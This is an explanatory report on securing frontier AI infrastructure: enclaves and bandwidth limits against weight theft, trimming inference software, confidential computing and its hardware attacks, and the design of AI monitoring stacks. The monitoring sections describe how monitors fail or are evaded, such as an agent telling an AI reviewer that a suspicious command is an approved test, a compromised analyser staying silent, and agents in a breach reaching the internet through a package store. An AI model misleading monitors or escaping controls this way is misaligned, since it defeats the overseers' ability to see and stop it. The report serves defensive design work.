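A finished model can run under a strict bandwidth limit because its weights do not change and its answers are tiny compared with them. Training has neither advantage. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion weights at two sites, storing each weight in two bytes, for a total of one terabyte. In the simplest method, the sites regularly exchange a correction for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model. At 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take 93 days, so a limit low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also make this kind of training impractical.

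Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make training across several sites infeasible. For reinforcement learning, they speculate that couriers could instead carry encrypted disks between sites once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against attacks by a state, since such links would make the couriers unnecessary.

Training at one site avoids this problem, but researchers would still work more slowly because they constantly change their code, and the draft standard requires every program in an enclave to be tested and signed. If approval took an hour, a researcher who normally tries twenty small changes a day could no longer do so. The rule also applies to researchers who study a model's internal workings, because they need direct access to the weights.

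The draft standard reduces this burden by letting people and AI agents run less thoroughly reviewed code in confined environments outside the enclaves. This should work well for experiments on smaller models. It is less helpful for studying how the most capable model behaves during training, because that model's weights have to stay inside the enclaves.

Existing standards offer little guidance on securing AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. In July, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The draft responds to the US government's call for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), but the draft's recommendations are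 basic.

### What exists so far

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete SL5 data centre, or let a skilled team attack one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working prototypes among the taskforce's planned results. It also predicts that, without a change of course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

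Because preparation takes so long, companies must commit money years before they know how dangerous or how large their models will be. They cannot add shielded rooms or new chip features at short notice. They also have to vet the people who will work in the data centre, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can do this well enough without government help.

Separate tests of diodes and of answer checking are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how well a whole centre would work. The most useful next test would be for a company to build one small enclave, put a worthless model of realistic size in it, and give a capable AI agent full control of the computers inside. This would be fairly cheap. The rate limit should hold even then. If the agent got the model out sooner than the limit allows, it would probably have found an exit that the designers had missed.

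## Running the model: the GPU software stack and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A company can keep a model's weights encrypted in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that producing an answer requires full access to the weights, the user's input and the output. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are still too slow to be practical for large models. The software that runs the model is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and on an ordinary server that software is very large.

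### What runs on an inference server

Running a finished model is called inference. A serving program, such as vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton, receives users' requests and groups them to keep the hardware busy. It relies on a machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, which turns the model into a long series of matrix calculations. Libraries contain ready-made code for those calculations, and a driver passes the work to the graphics processors (GPUs). Beneath these layers, the GPUs, the motherboard and other devices run their own built-in software, called firmware. Most servers also have a management controller, a small second computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely.

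The sizes in the table come from two studies led by Huaifeng Zhang at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) and *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025). A shared library is a file of compiled code that several programs can use.

| Layer | Published size | Who can change it |
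|---|---|---|
| Serving program (vLLM) | 170 shared libraries totalling 3.9 GB, including those of the next two layers | Anyone, because the source code is public |
| Framework (PyTorch) | 841 MB for its main GPU library | Anyone |
| GPU libraries (cuDNN) | About 1.55 GB | NVIDIA |
| GPU driver | – | NVIDIA, which publishes the source code of the part that runs in the kernel |
| GPU firmware | – | NVIDIA |
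| Motherboard firmware and management controller | – | Mainly the server's manufacturer |

PyTorch is also still growing. Its developers have added about 400,000 lines a year on average, and most of that code stays.

### How much of the code goes unused

Zhang and Ali-Eldin built a tool that records which functions a model uses while it runs, then blanks out the rest in the compiled libraries. It works without source code, which NVIDIA doesn't publish for cuDNN and some other libraries.

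The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, running on vLLM, used only about 7% of the 873,000 CPU functions. The tool removed 68% of the CPU code and 72% of the GPU code. The trimmed libraries produced the same output as the originals, and the results were similar for nine larger models spread over eight GPUs.

The GPU figure matters less for security than it seems. GPU libraries include separate versions of the same code for several generations of chip, and more than 80% of the blocks the tool deleted were for a different generation from the one in the test machine, so that GPU could not have loaded them anyway. The unused processor code is more of a concern, since it includes functions an attacker might find a way to call. Zhang and Ali-Eldin did not count how many vulnerabilities it contained.

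Their results also suggest that one trimmed set of CPU code might come close to serving several models, while a company would need to trim the GPU code again for each one. They compared five tasks that used PyTorch's main GPU library, two at a time. Of the CPU functions that either task in a pair used, at least 73% were used by both. For GPU routines, the overlap was between 6% and 42%.

### Which vulnerabilities disappear

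In the earlier study, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues took 15 whole containers that trained, adjusted or served a model, and deleted every file the task did not open. This removed 36% to 80% of each container's size and 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities.

The most serious vulnerabilities mostly remained. The table totals the results for all 15 containers. Some of the containers started from the same image, so it counts some vulnerabilities more than once.

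| Severity | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low or negligible | 5,555 | 903 | 84% |

A later study by the same group, *BLAFS* (Zhang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It removed 61% to 78% of the known vulnerabilities from four of NVIDIA's machine-learning containers, but 112 of the 138 critical ones remained.

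One likely reason is that both studies deleted only whole files, so a task that uses one function in a huge library keeps the entire library and all its flaws. One version of TensorFlow, a framework similar to PyTorch, had two critical and 59 high-severity vulnerabilities, and the main library has to stay for any task that runs on TensorFlow. As with BoringSSL, the code people need seems to carry more than its share of the risk.

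The best result, 99%, also overstates the gain in security. In one of the two containers that achieved it, 462 of the 887 vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package of descriptions of the Linux kernel's interfaces, which programmers need for compiling software. The package doesn't contain the kernel, and a container uses the host's kernel in any case, so deleting the package lowered the count without making the server any safer.

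In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) point out a more basic weakness of counting known vulnerabilities, which is that installing the fix for a known vulnerability usually takes less effort and carries less risk than deleting the code around it. Debloating is more useful against flaws that nobody has found yet, but it only helps if those flaws are in the deleted code.

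Machine-learning packages may have many such flaws. They made up 53% to 97% of the 15 containers by size but accounted for few of the known vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this code was safer or whether fewer people had examined it.

### What debloating breaks

Deleting files often stopped the containers from working. In the 2022 study, a tool called DockerSlim removed GPU libraries that the models needed. A second tool, Cimplifier, failed on some containers until the researchers modified it. In their later test of 22 containers, Cimplifier produced 7 working containers and DockerSlim's successor produced 8. These tools begin recording after the container has started, so they miss files that a program loads only at startup.

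BLAFS, the group's own tool, monitors the container's file system from the beginning, and all 22 containers it trimmed worked. But this showed only that they could repeat tasks the tool had already monitored. When the researchers ran eight new tasks on two of the trimmed machine-learning containers, five of the tasks failed.

All eight succeeded once BLAFS also kept packages related to the ones in use. This made the two trimmed containers 54% and 64% larger, but still less than a third of their original size. BLAFS can also fetch a missing file when a program requests it. This prevents failures but restores deleted code, so the tool's high-security setting turns fetching off.

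Debloating tools, which cut code out of individual programs, have a worse record. Brown and colleagues tested ten of them on 20 programs written in C or C++. Only 22% of the attempts on medium and complex programs produced a version that could complete a basic performance test. Across all the programs, 90 debloated versions passed that test, but closer testing found errors or crashes in 25 of them. Another 39 still had features that the tool should have removed, which left 26 successes.

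Twenty of those successes came from tools that delete only code the program could never run. Tools that tried to remove working features succeeded in 6 of 180 attempts. Brown and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate the failures, because they had built two of the ten tools themselves and one of those two produced no working programs.

Removing needed code can also create vulnerabilities. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, compared the output of eight tools with hand-trimmed versions of 11 programs. Tools that analyse a program as it runs removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They often deleted code that stops parallel tasks from interfering with each other. They also often deleted error handling, because tests rarely trigger errors. Tools that analyse the code without running it were safer but sometimes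 kept every unneeded function. *A Soundness and Precision Benchmark for Java Debloating Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off in Java.

An inference server handles many requests in parallel and receives input from strangers, so it needs the code that these tools tend to delete. A recording of normal use is also least likely to include the unusual input an attacker would send.

People did much better. Two members of Bilal's team trimmed each program independently and agreed almost perfectly on what to keep. They cut nginx, a web server, from about 80,000 lines to 35,000, and it could still serve static files. The work was slow and required understanding the whole program, much like Google's trimming of OpenSSL. AI coding agents could now do a lot of it, as long as someone tests the result on hostile input as well as ordinary requests.

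### Recent flaws in the serving software

Researchers have disclosed serious flaws in several parts of machine-learning software since the Chalmers group asked whether it was safer or just less examined. The security company Wiz disclosed the first two in the table.

| Component | Flaw | Possible consequence | Which servers were exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs | CVE-2025-23266 | A program in a container takes control of the host | Those with a compatibility feature that operators could turn off |
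| NVIDIA Triton | CVE-2025-23319 and two related flaws | An outsider takes control of the server and can steal the model | Those using the part that runs models through Python |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | An attacker on the network runs code on the server | Those using Mooncake, an add-on for moving cached data between machines |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | An outsider runs code on the server | Those serving a model that accepts video |

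These flaws were all in code for sharing hardware, connecting components or accepting more kinds of input, not in the arithmetic that turns weights into answers. A company that served only text from a single machine could have avoided both vLLM flaws by leaving out Mooncake and the video decoder, which it did not need.

The Container Toolkit is harder to avoid, because a container needs some way to reach the GPU. Running the container in a virtual machine with its own GPU would limit the damage, since an attacker who escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine. But if that virtual machine held the model's weights, the attacker could steal them without escaping it.

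### The management controller and firmware

Trimming the serving software does not secure the management controller, a separate computer that controls the server. According to NIST's July draft, the controller works independently of the main operating system and usually has its own network. It can change startup settings, install new firmware and decide how the machine starts. NIST lists several kinds of vulnerability in these controllers, including leaked credentials, memory errors and interfaces that give an outsider full remote access.

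An attacker who takes over the controller may be able to alter UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system. Malicious code there can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A server with a minimal operating system would be just as exposed, because the attacker's code runs before the operating system starts.

NIST does not suggest removing the controller. Large AI data centres have hardware failures every day, sometimes every hour, and someone has to restart the machines. But restarting a machine and reading its temperature require very little software. Much of the danger comes from the controller's other powers, especially installing firmware. A manufacturer could offer a controller without those powers, so someone would have to visit the machine to change its firmware. This would suit a small, high-security centre better than one with 100,000 servers.

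NIST's main defense against firmware attacks is a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that checks each piece of software before it runs. This adds a component, but the owner needs to place less trust in the rest of the system because altered firmware should fail the check. The check doesn't protect against flaws in the approved firmware.

NIST warns that if software does not clear a GPU's memory properly, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. It also cites research that used a version of Rowhammer to alter a model in GPU memory. The attack made the model much less accurate but did not steal it.

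### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC), an inference service with much less software on each server, to answer requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. PCC is mainly meant to keep users' data secret from everyone, including Apple's staff, rather than to protect model weights. But if administrators have no way to read a user's request on a server, an intruder also has fewer ways to read the weights there.

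Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers built around the company's own chips. Their operating system is based on parts of iOS and macOS and includes only what the servers need to run language models. Apple left out general-purpose debugging tools and the remote shell, the usual tool for running commands on a distant machine. It also wrote new software for running the models, largely in Swift, a memory-safe language.

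The servers have no general logging system either. They can send out only the kinds of records and measurements that Apple specified in advance and reviewed. This prevents a common accident, in which a program logs a user's private data because a programmer once needed it to find a bug.

These omissions make the servers harder to run. When a server malfunctions, engineers can't log in to investigate, so they have to work from a few approved measurements and try to reproduce the problem elsewhere. Apple can accept this partly because it controls the chips, the operating system, the models and the devices that send the requests.

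PCC also lets outsiders check what software is running. Apple records a fingerprint of every release in a public log that it can add to but not alter. A user's device sends a request only after the server proves which software it started with and the device confirms that the release is in the log. Apple promised to publish the software images within 90 days so that researchers could inspect them. These measures meet Hurst's condition that the small program be the one actually running.

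In October 2024, Apple released tools for running the PCC software on a Mac, published the source code of some parts, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. It is unclear whether outsiders have found a serious flaw since then. A lack of reports would be stronger evidence that PCC is secure if someone had published a search of it as thorough as the AI searches of OpenSSL and curl.

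Publishing the software also helps attackers, whose AI models can search the same images for flaws. For a small system, publishing is probably still worthwhile. Well-funded attackers might get the software anyway, and publishing it lets many more people look for flaws and report them to Apple.

### How confidential computing shrinks what a company must trust

Few companies can rebuild their whole stack as Apple did. Confidential computing is an alternative that leaves the software as large as before but stops much of it from reading the weights. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory, so the host's operating system and VMM are no longer part of the TCB for secrecy, although they can still shut the machine down.

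The machine receives the key to the weights only after it passes attestation, in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for its two highest security levels, provided that people have audited the code in the protected area and the hardware resists physical attacks.

| What the attacker controls | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
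|---|---|---|
| The host's operating system or VMM | Can read the weights | Sees encrypted memory |
| The startup software | Can read the weights | Should fail attestation, so the key never arrives |
| The serving program | Can read the weights | Can still read them if the program runs in the protected area |
| The chip maker's signing keys | Can alter the firmware | Can fake the proof that the server is protected |

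The third row shows the main limit. If a company puts vLLM and all 3.9 GB of its libraries in the protected area, every flaw that a user's request can reach is still dangerous. Attestation proves that the server is running the approved version of vLLM, but not that this version is safe. A server running Triton with its 2025 flaws would have passed the check until the company withdrew its approval of the old version.

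Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that could avoid some of this by giving the decryption key only to the GPU. The main processor passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, so most of the serving program is no longer part of the TCB. In some other designs, which have protected areas on both the processor and the GPU, the processor's software has to be trusted because it decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them before passing them on. With the GPU-only design, the company would still have to make sure that the GPU ran only approved code, because malicious code there could send the weights back out.

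GPU support for this is fairly new. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give NVIDIA's H100 as an example of a GPU with built-in support. A company can attach a GPU without built-in support to the processor's protected area, but the GPU itself then doesn't enforce the protection.

A frontier model also needs many GPUs. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so it would need at least 25 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. The links between the GPUs carry confidential data, so they need protection too. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips can encrypt those links.

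### Attacks on the protected area

The processor makers' memory encryption has a weakness that researchers have exploited in two ways. To save time, it always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. Someone who watches the encrypted memory can therefore see when the data changes and when it returns to an earlier value.

In 2021, *CipherLeaks* showed that this was enough for a malicious host to recover secret keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology, without decrypting the memory. Newer AMD processors can stop the host from seeing the encrypted values.

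That fix does not stop someone who connects a device directly to the memory. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that does this with equipment costing less than $1,000. The team extracted the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations, which let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They showed that the attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection, because the GPU relies on the processor's attestation to show that the two are working together securely.

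Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers who can tamper with the hardware in this way. This gap is tolerable for a company that runs its model in its own guarded building, because an attacker would have to get past the guards, open a server and attach the device unnoticed. The gap matters more for a company that rents servers. Such companies often buy confidential computing to keep their weights secret from the server provider, but it protects least against the provider's staff, who can open the servers whenever they like.

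PCC also relies on attestation, so it depends on hardware in a similar way. Apple inspects its servers during manufacture and hides which user sent each request, which makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Hiding the user doesn't protect the model's weights, because every server that runs the model has a copy.

### Which layers could be made small

The serving program and the framework could shrink the most. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *llama2.c*, which runs Llama 2 models with about 700 lines of C and no framework. It uses the CPU and is far too slow to serve a frontier model to the public, but it shows that the calculations need very little code. Most of the other code in serving programs and frameworks is there for speed, training, and support for many models and kinds of chip.

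A company that serves one text model on one type of GPU could therefore write a much smaller server. It would need code to receive requests, group them, manage the GPU's memory and run a fixed list of calculations. It could leave out training, video, add-ons and support for other chips. Even if the server took 20,000 lines, it would be less than half the size of Firecracker, and small enough for people to review and for AI to prove at least some of its properties.

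A private server is less flexible than vLLM and probably slower. vLLM's users get support for new models and faster methods from a large community, while a private server's owner has to write each improvement. The owner also loses the free searches for flaws that outsiders carry out on popular software, as with a private replacement for curl. A private server still seems worthwhile for a company's most valuable model, which might stay in service for months, but not for an experiment that lasts a day.

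GPU libraries are an intermediate case. In five of the 15 containers that Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues examined, the task used less than 1% of cuDNN by size. A company can delete files that its model does not open, but it can't inspect the source code of the rest. It could write its own GPU routines instead. This takes rare skills, though AI models are getting better at it too.

Customers depend mostly on the chip maker for the driver and firmware. They can turn off some features and install updates promptly, but they cannot replace NVIDIA's firmware with a smaller version of their own, because the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Confidential computing increases this dependence, because the GPU's firmware then enforces the protection and customers rely on the chip maker's keys to verify that firmware.

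Companies that design their own chips, such as Apple, Google and Amazon, can simplify these layers themselves. Other companies can ask for smaller firmware and for permission to inspect it, which large customers may be able to get. Until then, a company that doubts the firmware needs a defence outside the server, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave.

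## Monitoring software: Log4j, CrowdStrike and what a monitor must contain

Limits on speed and access restrict what an AI system can do, but people need a monitor to see what it is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, says that monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, and then trigger an automated safeguard or a human review.

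Monitors are harder to simplify than sandboxes or weight stores. A sandbox can reject input it doesn't need, but a monitor has to read whatever the watched system produces. Monitors also often run with high privilege, because a program can't record events it has no permission to access. They become more useful the more they read, so removing a feature may mean missing an attack.

### Log4Shell: an optional feature in a logging library

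Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write log entries. It records what a program passes to it and doesn't look for attacks, so its job is about the simplest in monitoring. A vulnerability in Log4j, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, became public in December 2021 and was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. An attacker who could get chosen text into a server's log could run code on that server. Getting text into the log was often easy, because servers log many things that strangers send them.

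The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, traces the flaw to July 2013 in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). A user asked for Log4j to support lookups through JNDI, a Java service for fetching data and objects, and supplied the code. The project's volunteers accepted it the next day. Log4j could also carry out lookups that it found in the text of a log message. The danger came from combining these two features, each of which looked reasonable by itself.

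Hardly anyone seems to have needed lookups inside messages. The Apache Log4j issue-tracker entry *Message lookups should be disabled by default* reports that the project's developers searched GitHub and Stack Overflow and found no sign of anyone using them. The search covered only public code, so it could have missed private users. Every program that logged with Log4j still used a little processor time searching each message for lookups that were almost never there.

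By mid-December 2021, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, and security staff had hundreds of millions of devices to check. There was no list of where the library was used. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, or about 16 people working full time for a year. Attackers did less damage than many experts had predicted, though the Board warns that many organisations don't collect the data that would show the damage. The Board expects vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

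Log4j's developers first turned message lookups off by default. Within days they released another version that deleted the lookups and also turned JNDI off, as The Register's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021) reported. The Apache Log4j project described the deletion as extra hardening that the original flaw did not require. But the Cyber Safety Review Board lists another flaw that also let attackers run code and that only the second version fixed, so turning the lookups off had apparently not been enough.

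Some operators who couldn't upgrade right away instead deleted the one file in the library that contained the vulnerable code. Few cases support deletion so clearly, since almost no one used the file and Log4j could still log without it. But a line count would not have revealed the danger. The 2013 addition was small, and it was unsafe because it made Log4j act on the text it was supposed to store.

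### Could a reviewer have caught it?

Log4j's volunteer developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have found the flaw, but that an extensive audit might have. The Board concluded that an experienced reviewer could have spotted it in 2013, but the team had no such reviewer. A talk at a major security conference described the dangers of JNDI lookups in 2016, five years before anyone reported the flaw in Log4j.

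AI models can now do some of this reviewing. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs in a database, an image library and two compression tools. A logic bug is one where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reading the code and trying out its ideas. When the researchers also told it which rule each program should obey, it found 20. Even with a model's help, fuzzing found none without the rule and one with it.

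Log4j broke a simple rule: text in a log message must never cause code to run. AI reviewers will probably check a component much better if its job is narrow enough to have rules like this than if nobody can define its job. This advantage of simple design has little to do with the number of lines of code. AI reviewers are also improving. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, while Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

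In separate tests, Anthropic's researchers found previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux eBPF verifier and Caliptra, an open design for a hardware root of trust. It is unclear whether AI has found a serious flaw in a dedicated security or logging product. The eBPF verifier is the closest example, because many Linux monitoring tools collect events by loading small programs into the kernel through eBPF. The verifier is supposed to keep this safe by rejecting any program that could harm the kernel, so a flaw in it can let a harmful program through.

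### CrowdStrike: a rule file that crashed 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of an attack, and on Windows part of it runs in the kernel. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to the sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations.

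The outage was a failure of availability. The computers stopped working, but nobody attacked them or gained access to them. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that an attacker could not have used the bug to gain privileges or run code remotely. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but says outsiders reviewed it.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong. Between software releases, the company sends its sensors files of new detection rules. In February 2024, it introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to check against them. The mistake did no harm for months because every rule of this type allowed any value in the last field, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July, a new rule required a particular value there, and the sensor read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

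CrowdStrike had a separate program for rejecting bad rules. It checked each rule against a definition that wrongly listed 21 fields, so it approved the faulty rule. A formal proof fails in the same way when its specification is wrong. The company also didn't release these rules in stages, which would have let it stop the update after the first machines crashed. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

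CrowdStrike's sensor acts on the rules it receives, so a new rule can make it run code in a way that no earlier rule did. This is true even though the rule files are, as CrowdStrike points out, configuration data and not code. If a company freezes its monitor's software but sends it new rules every day, the monitor's behaviour can therefore still change.

A memory-safe language would have prevented the bad read, but not necessarily the crash. Rust normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of a list, and stopping a kernel driver can also crash the machine. Interpreting the rules outside the kernel would have helped more.

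### Why monitors run in the kernel

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives several reasons for putting security products in the kernel. There, they can monitor every new process and file operation. They can start before most malicious software does, and they are harder to switch off, even for attackers with administrator rights. They may also handle heavy network traffic faster. But running in the kernel makes them less resilient, because kernel code can't fail and restart like an ordinary program.

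Microsoft recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel to collect events and block actions. Everything else, including updates and rule interpretation, can run outside the kernel. Under this design, the July error would probably have crashed one program and left Windows running. Microsoft sells a competing product and uses kernel drivers itself, but its argument does not depend on either fact. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows, and that in 2024 Windows could not yet support a robust security product without a kernel driver.

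Even with the interpreter moved out, a bad rule could crash the monitor every time it restarted, leaving the machine unmonitored. The owner would then have to choose between continuing without a monitor and stopping. A hospital would probably want its computers to keep running. A company testing a dangerous model should want the test to stop, even though flaws in the monitor will then sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

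### The parts of an AI monitoring stack

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that watch its internal use of AI models: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. These layers analyse evidence that other software must first gather, carry and store. The table follows an event, such as an agent's command, through a typical stack.

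| Part | Can it be small and fixed? | Can a proof cover it? | What simplifying it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event collector | Yes, if it copies events without interpreting them | Mostly | Context, such as which task an event belongs to |
| Transport | Yes | Yes | Automatic resending of lost events, if the link is one-way |
| Tamper-resistant log | Yes | Yes | Fast searching and easy deletion of private data |
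| Parser | Only for a few fixed formats | Yes, for those formats | Events in new or unusual formats |
| Classifier or AI reviewer | A simple classifier can, but an AI reviewer can't | The calculation, but not the judgment | Recognition of unfamiliar behaviour |
| Alert | Yes | Its delivery, but not what people do about it | Explanations and the grouping of related events |
| Stop mechanism | Yes | Yes | Milder responses, such as pausing one agent |

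The collector should sit where the agent can't change it, such as in the proxy that handles a sandbox's network requests or the service that runs its commands. It only needs to add a time, a serial number and the agent's identity to each event. The collector would be smaller if it accepted only records specified in advance, as Apple does to protect its users' data, but it would then miss events that nobody had thought of.

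A log can reveal tampering with very little code. Each entry gets a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry and *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, the last 501 fingerprints no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so a different machine must keep a copy of recent fingerprints. The method can detect changes made after the log was written, but not events the collector failed to record or false statements the agent wrote.

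The parser, which turns raw events into fields that other programs can use, is a likely place for ordinary vulnerabilities. Log4j and the CrowdStrike sensor both failed in code that interpreted text or rules. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries cover similar code, and a company could ask for the same kind of proof for its log parser. That proof would not rule out the parser misreading a dangerous command as harmless.

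### Why the reviewer is the largest part

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes as it runs. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. That takes a few lines of code, and people could prove that the arithmetic is correct. But they can't write a formal definition of deception to check the probe against, so the proof wouldn't show whether its alarms are right.

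An AI reviewer needs far more software because it is a large model. It runs on the same kind of serving program, GPU libraries, driver and firmware as the model it watches. A company might confine its agents with Firecracker, which has 50,000 lines of code, and then use several gigabytes of compiled libraries to read the agents' output. A flaw in those libraries would do less harm if they ran on a separate machine with no control over the agents, but they would still receive hostile text.

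Delivering alerts is easy, but handling large numbers of them is hard. Suppose a company has a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 833 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If another layer dismissed 99% of the false alarms, one person could review the remaining 100 in a day.

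Extra layers can make a monitor miss more dangerous sessions if each layer sees only what the one before it flagged. Three such layers that each catch 90% of the dangerous sessions reaching them would together catch 0.9³, or about 73%. An attacker would also have to mislead only one of them. Even an accurate alert is useless if people misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did several times before the July breach.

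The stop mechanism can be the simplest part. A switch that cuts the network or the power needs no parser and doesn't rely on the machine it stops. But it may also stop a thousand other agents along with the intended one, and operators who lose a day's work to a false alarm will be slower to use the switch next time. Anyone who can trigger false alarms can also interrupt the company's work.

### A small collector and a large analyser

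The table suggests a general design in which a small, trusted collector copies events, writes them to the log and sends them to a large analyser on another machine. The analyser contains the parser and the AI reviewer, and the company assumes that someone may eventually break into it. The link carries data only from the collector to the analyser, which a data diode can enforce. An attacker who takes over the analyser therefore can't use that link to change the log, switch off the collector or reach the agents.

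Microsoft's advice for Windows is a weaker version of the same idea, because it keeps the sensor and the rest of the product on one machine. In either version, the company can replace the analyser as often as it likes without changing the trusted part. It can also run several analysers on the same events, or analyse last year's log again with a better model.

The most serious remaining problem is that an attacker can mislead the analyser without breaking into it. An agent might write that a suspicious command is part of an approved test, and an AI reviewer might accept the claim. This exploits no software flaw, so neither a smaller collector nor a proof would help. Reviewers built on different models may disagree about such a message, which at least gives people a reason to investigate.

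A compromised analyser could also report nothing, which would look the same as a day without incidents. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. A company could mix such tests with real events at random times and raise an alarm whenever the analyser misses a test. Suppose an attacker controls the analyser and can recognise 90% of the tests, answering those correctly and ignoring the rest. The chance of passing 20 tests in a row would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

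A one-way link also prevents the analyser from stopping the agents, so the company needs a return path. This path should allow as few messages as possible, ideally only "stop", so that a compromised analyser could do no more to the agents' machine than interrupt its work. To cover crashes, the stop mechanism could also halt the agents if it stops receiving a regular signal from the analyser. A compromised analyser could keep sending that signal, so this measure works better against accidents than against attackers.

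The last difficulty is the volume of data. If a probe reads 10,000 two-byte numbers for each token, the readings take up 160,000 bits, 5,000 times as much as the token's text. A link limited to 1 megabit per second to protect a model's weights could carry the readings for only about six tokens per second. The probe therefore has to run next to the model and send out only its score, which adds code to the most protected part of the system.

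### Thin and rich monitors

A thin monitor checks a few kinds of event against fixed rules. For example, it might raise an alarm whenever a sandbox contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. It is hard to break but misses a great deal. A rich monitor, which interprets commands, files and the model's written reasoning, detects much more but gives an attacker more ways to break or mislead it.

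OpenAI's July breach shows how a thin monitor can fail even if no one compromises it. The agents reached the internet through the package store, so a rule that the containers may contact only the store would have raised no alarm. A similar rule on the store's own outgoing connections might have caught them. Someone has to choose the right place for a thin monitor in advance, but a rich monitor that reads the agents' reasoning could have detected the plan whatever route the traffic took.

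Some invented numbers show when each is worth having. Suppose the thin monitor notices 40% of serious incidents and attackers defeat it 1% of the time, while the rich monitor notices 90% unless attackers defeat it. If the two work independently, they catch these shares of incidents:

| Chance that attackers defeat the rich monitor | Thin monitor alone | Rich monitor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
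| 10% | 40% | 81% | 89% |
| 30% | 40% | 63% | 78% |
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 61% |
| 90% | 40% | 9% | 45% |

The rich monitor alone is better than the thin one alone until attackers can defeat the rich one about 56% of the time. Having both is better in every row. The thin monitor's advantage grows as the rich one becomes less reliable. That decline in reliability may already be happening, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

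These figures hold only if a broken monitor does nothing worse than miss incidents. But if a rich monitor runs in the kernel of the watched machine, an attacker who takes it over controls the machine, and a mistake in it can crash the machine, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. Such a monitor could increase the total risk even if it catches many incidents. The case for a monitor that reads more therefore depends on running it outside the watched machine and giving it no power except to raise an alarm or stop the work.

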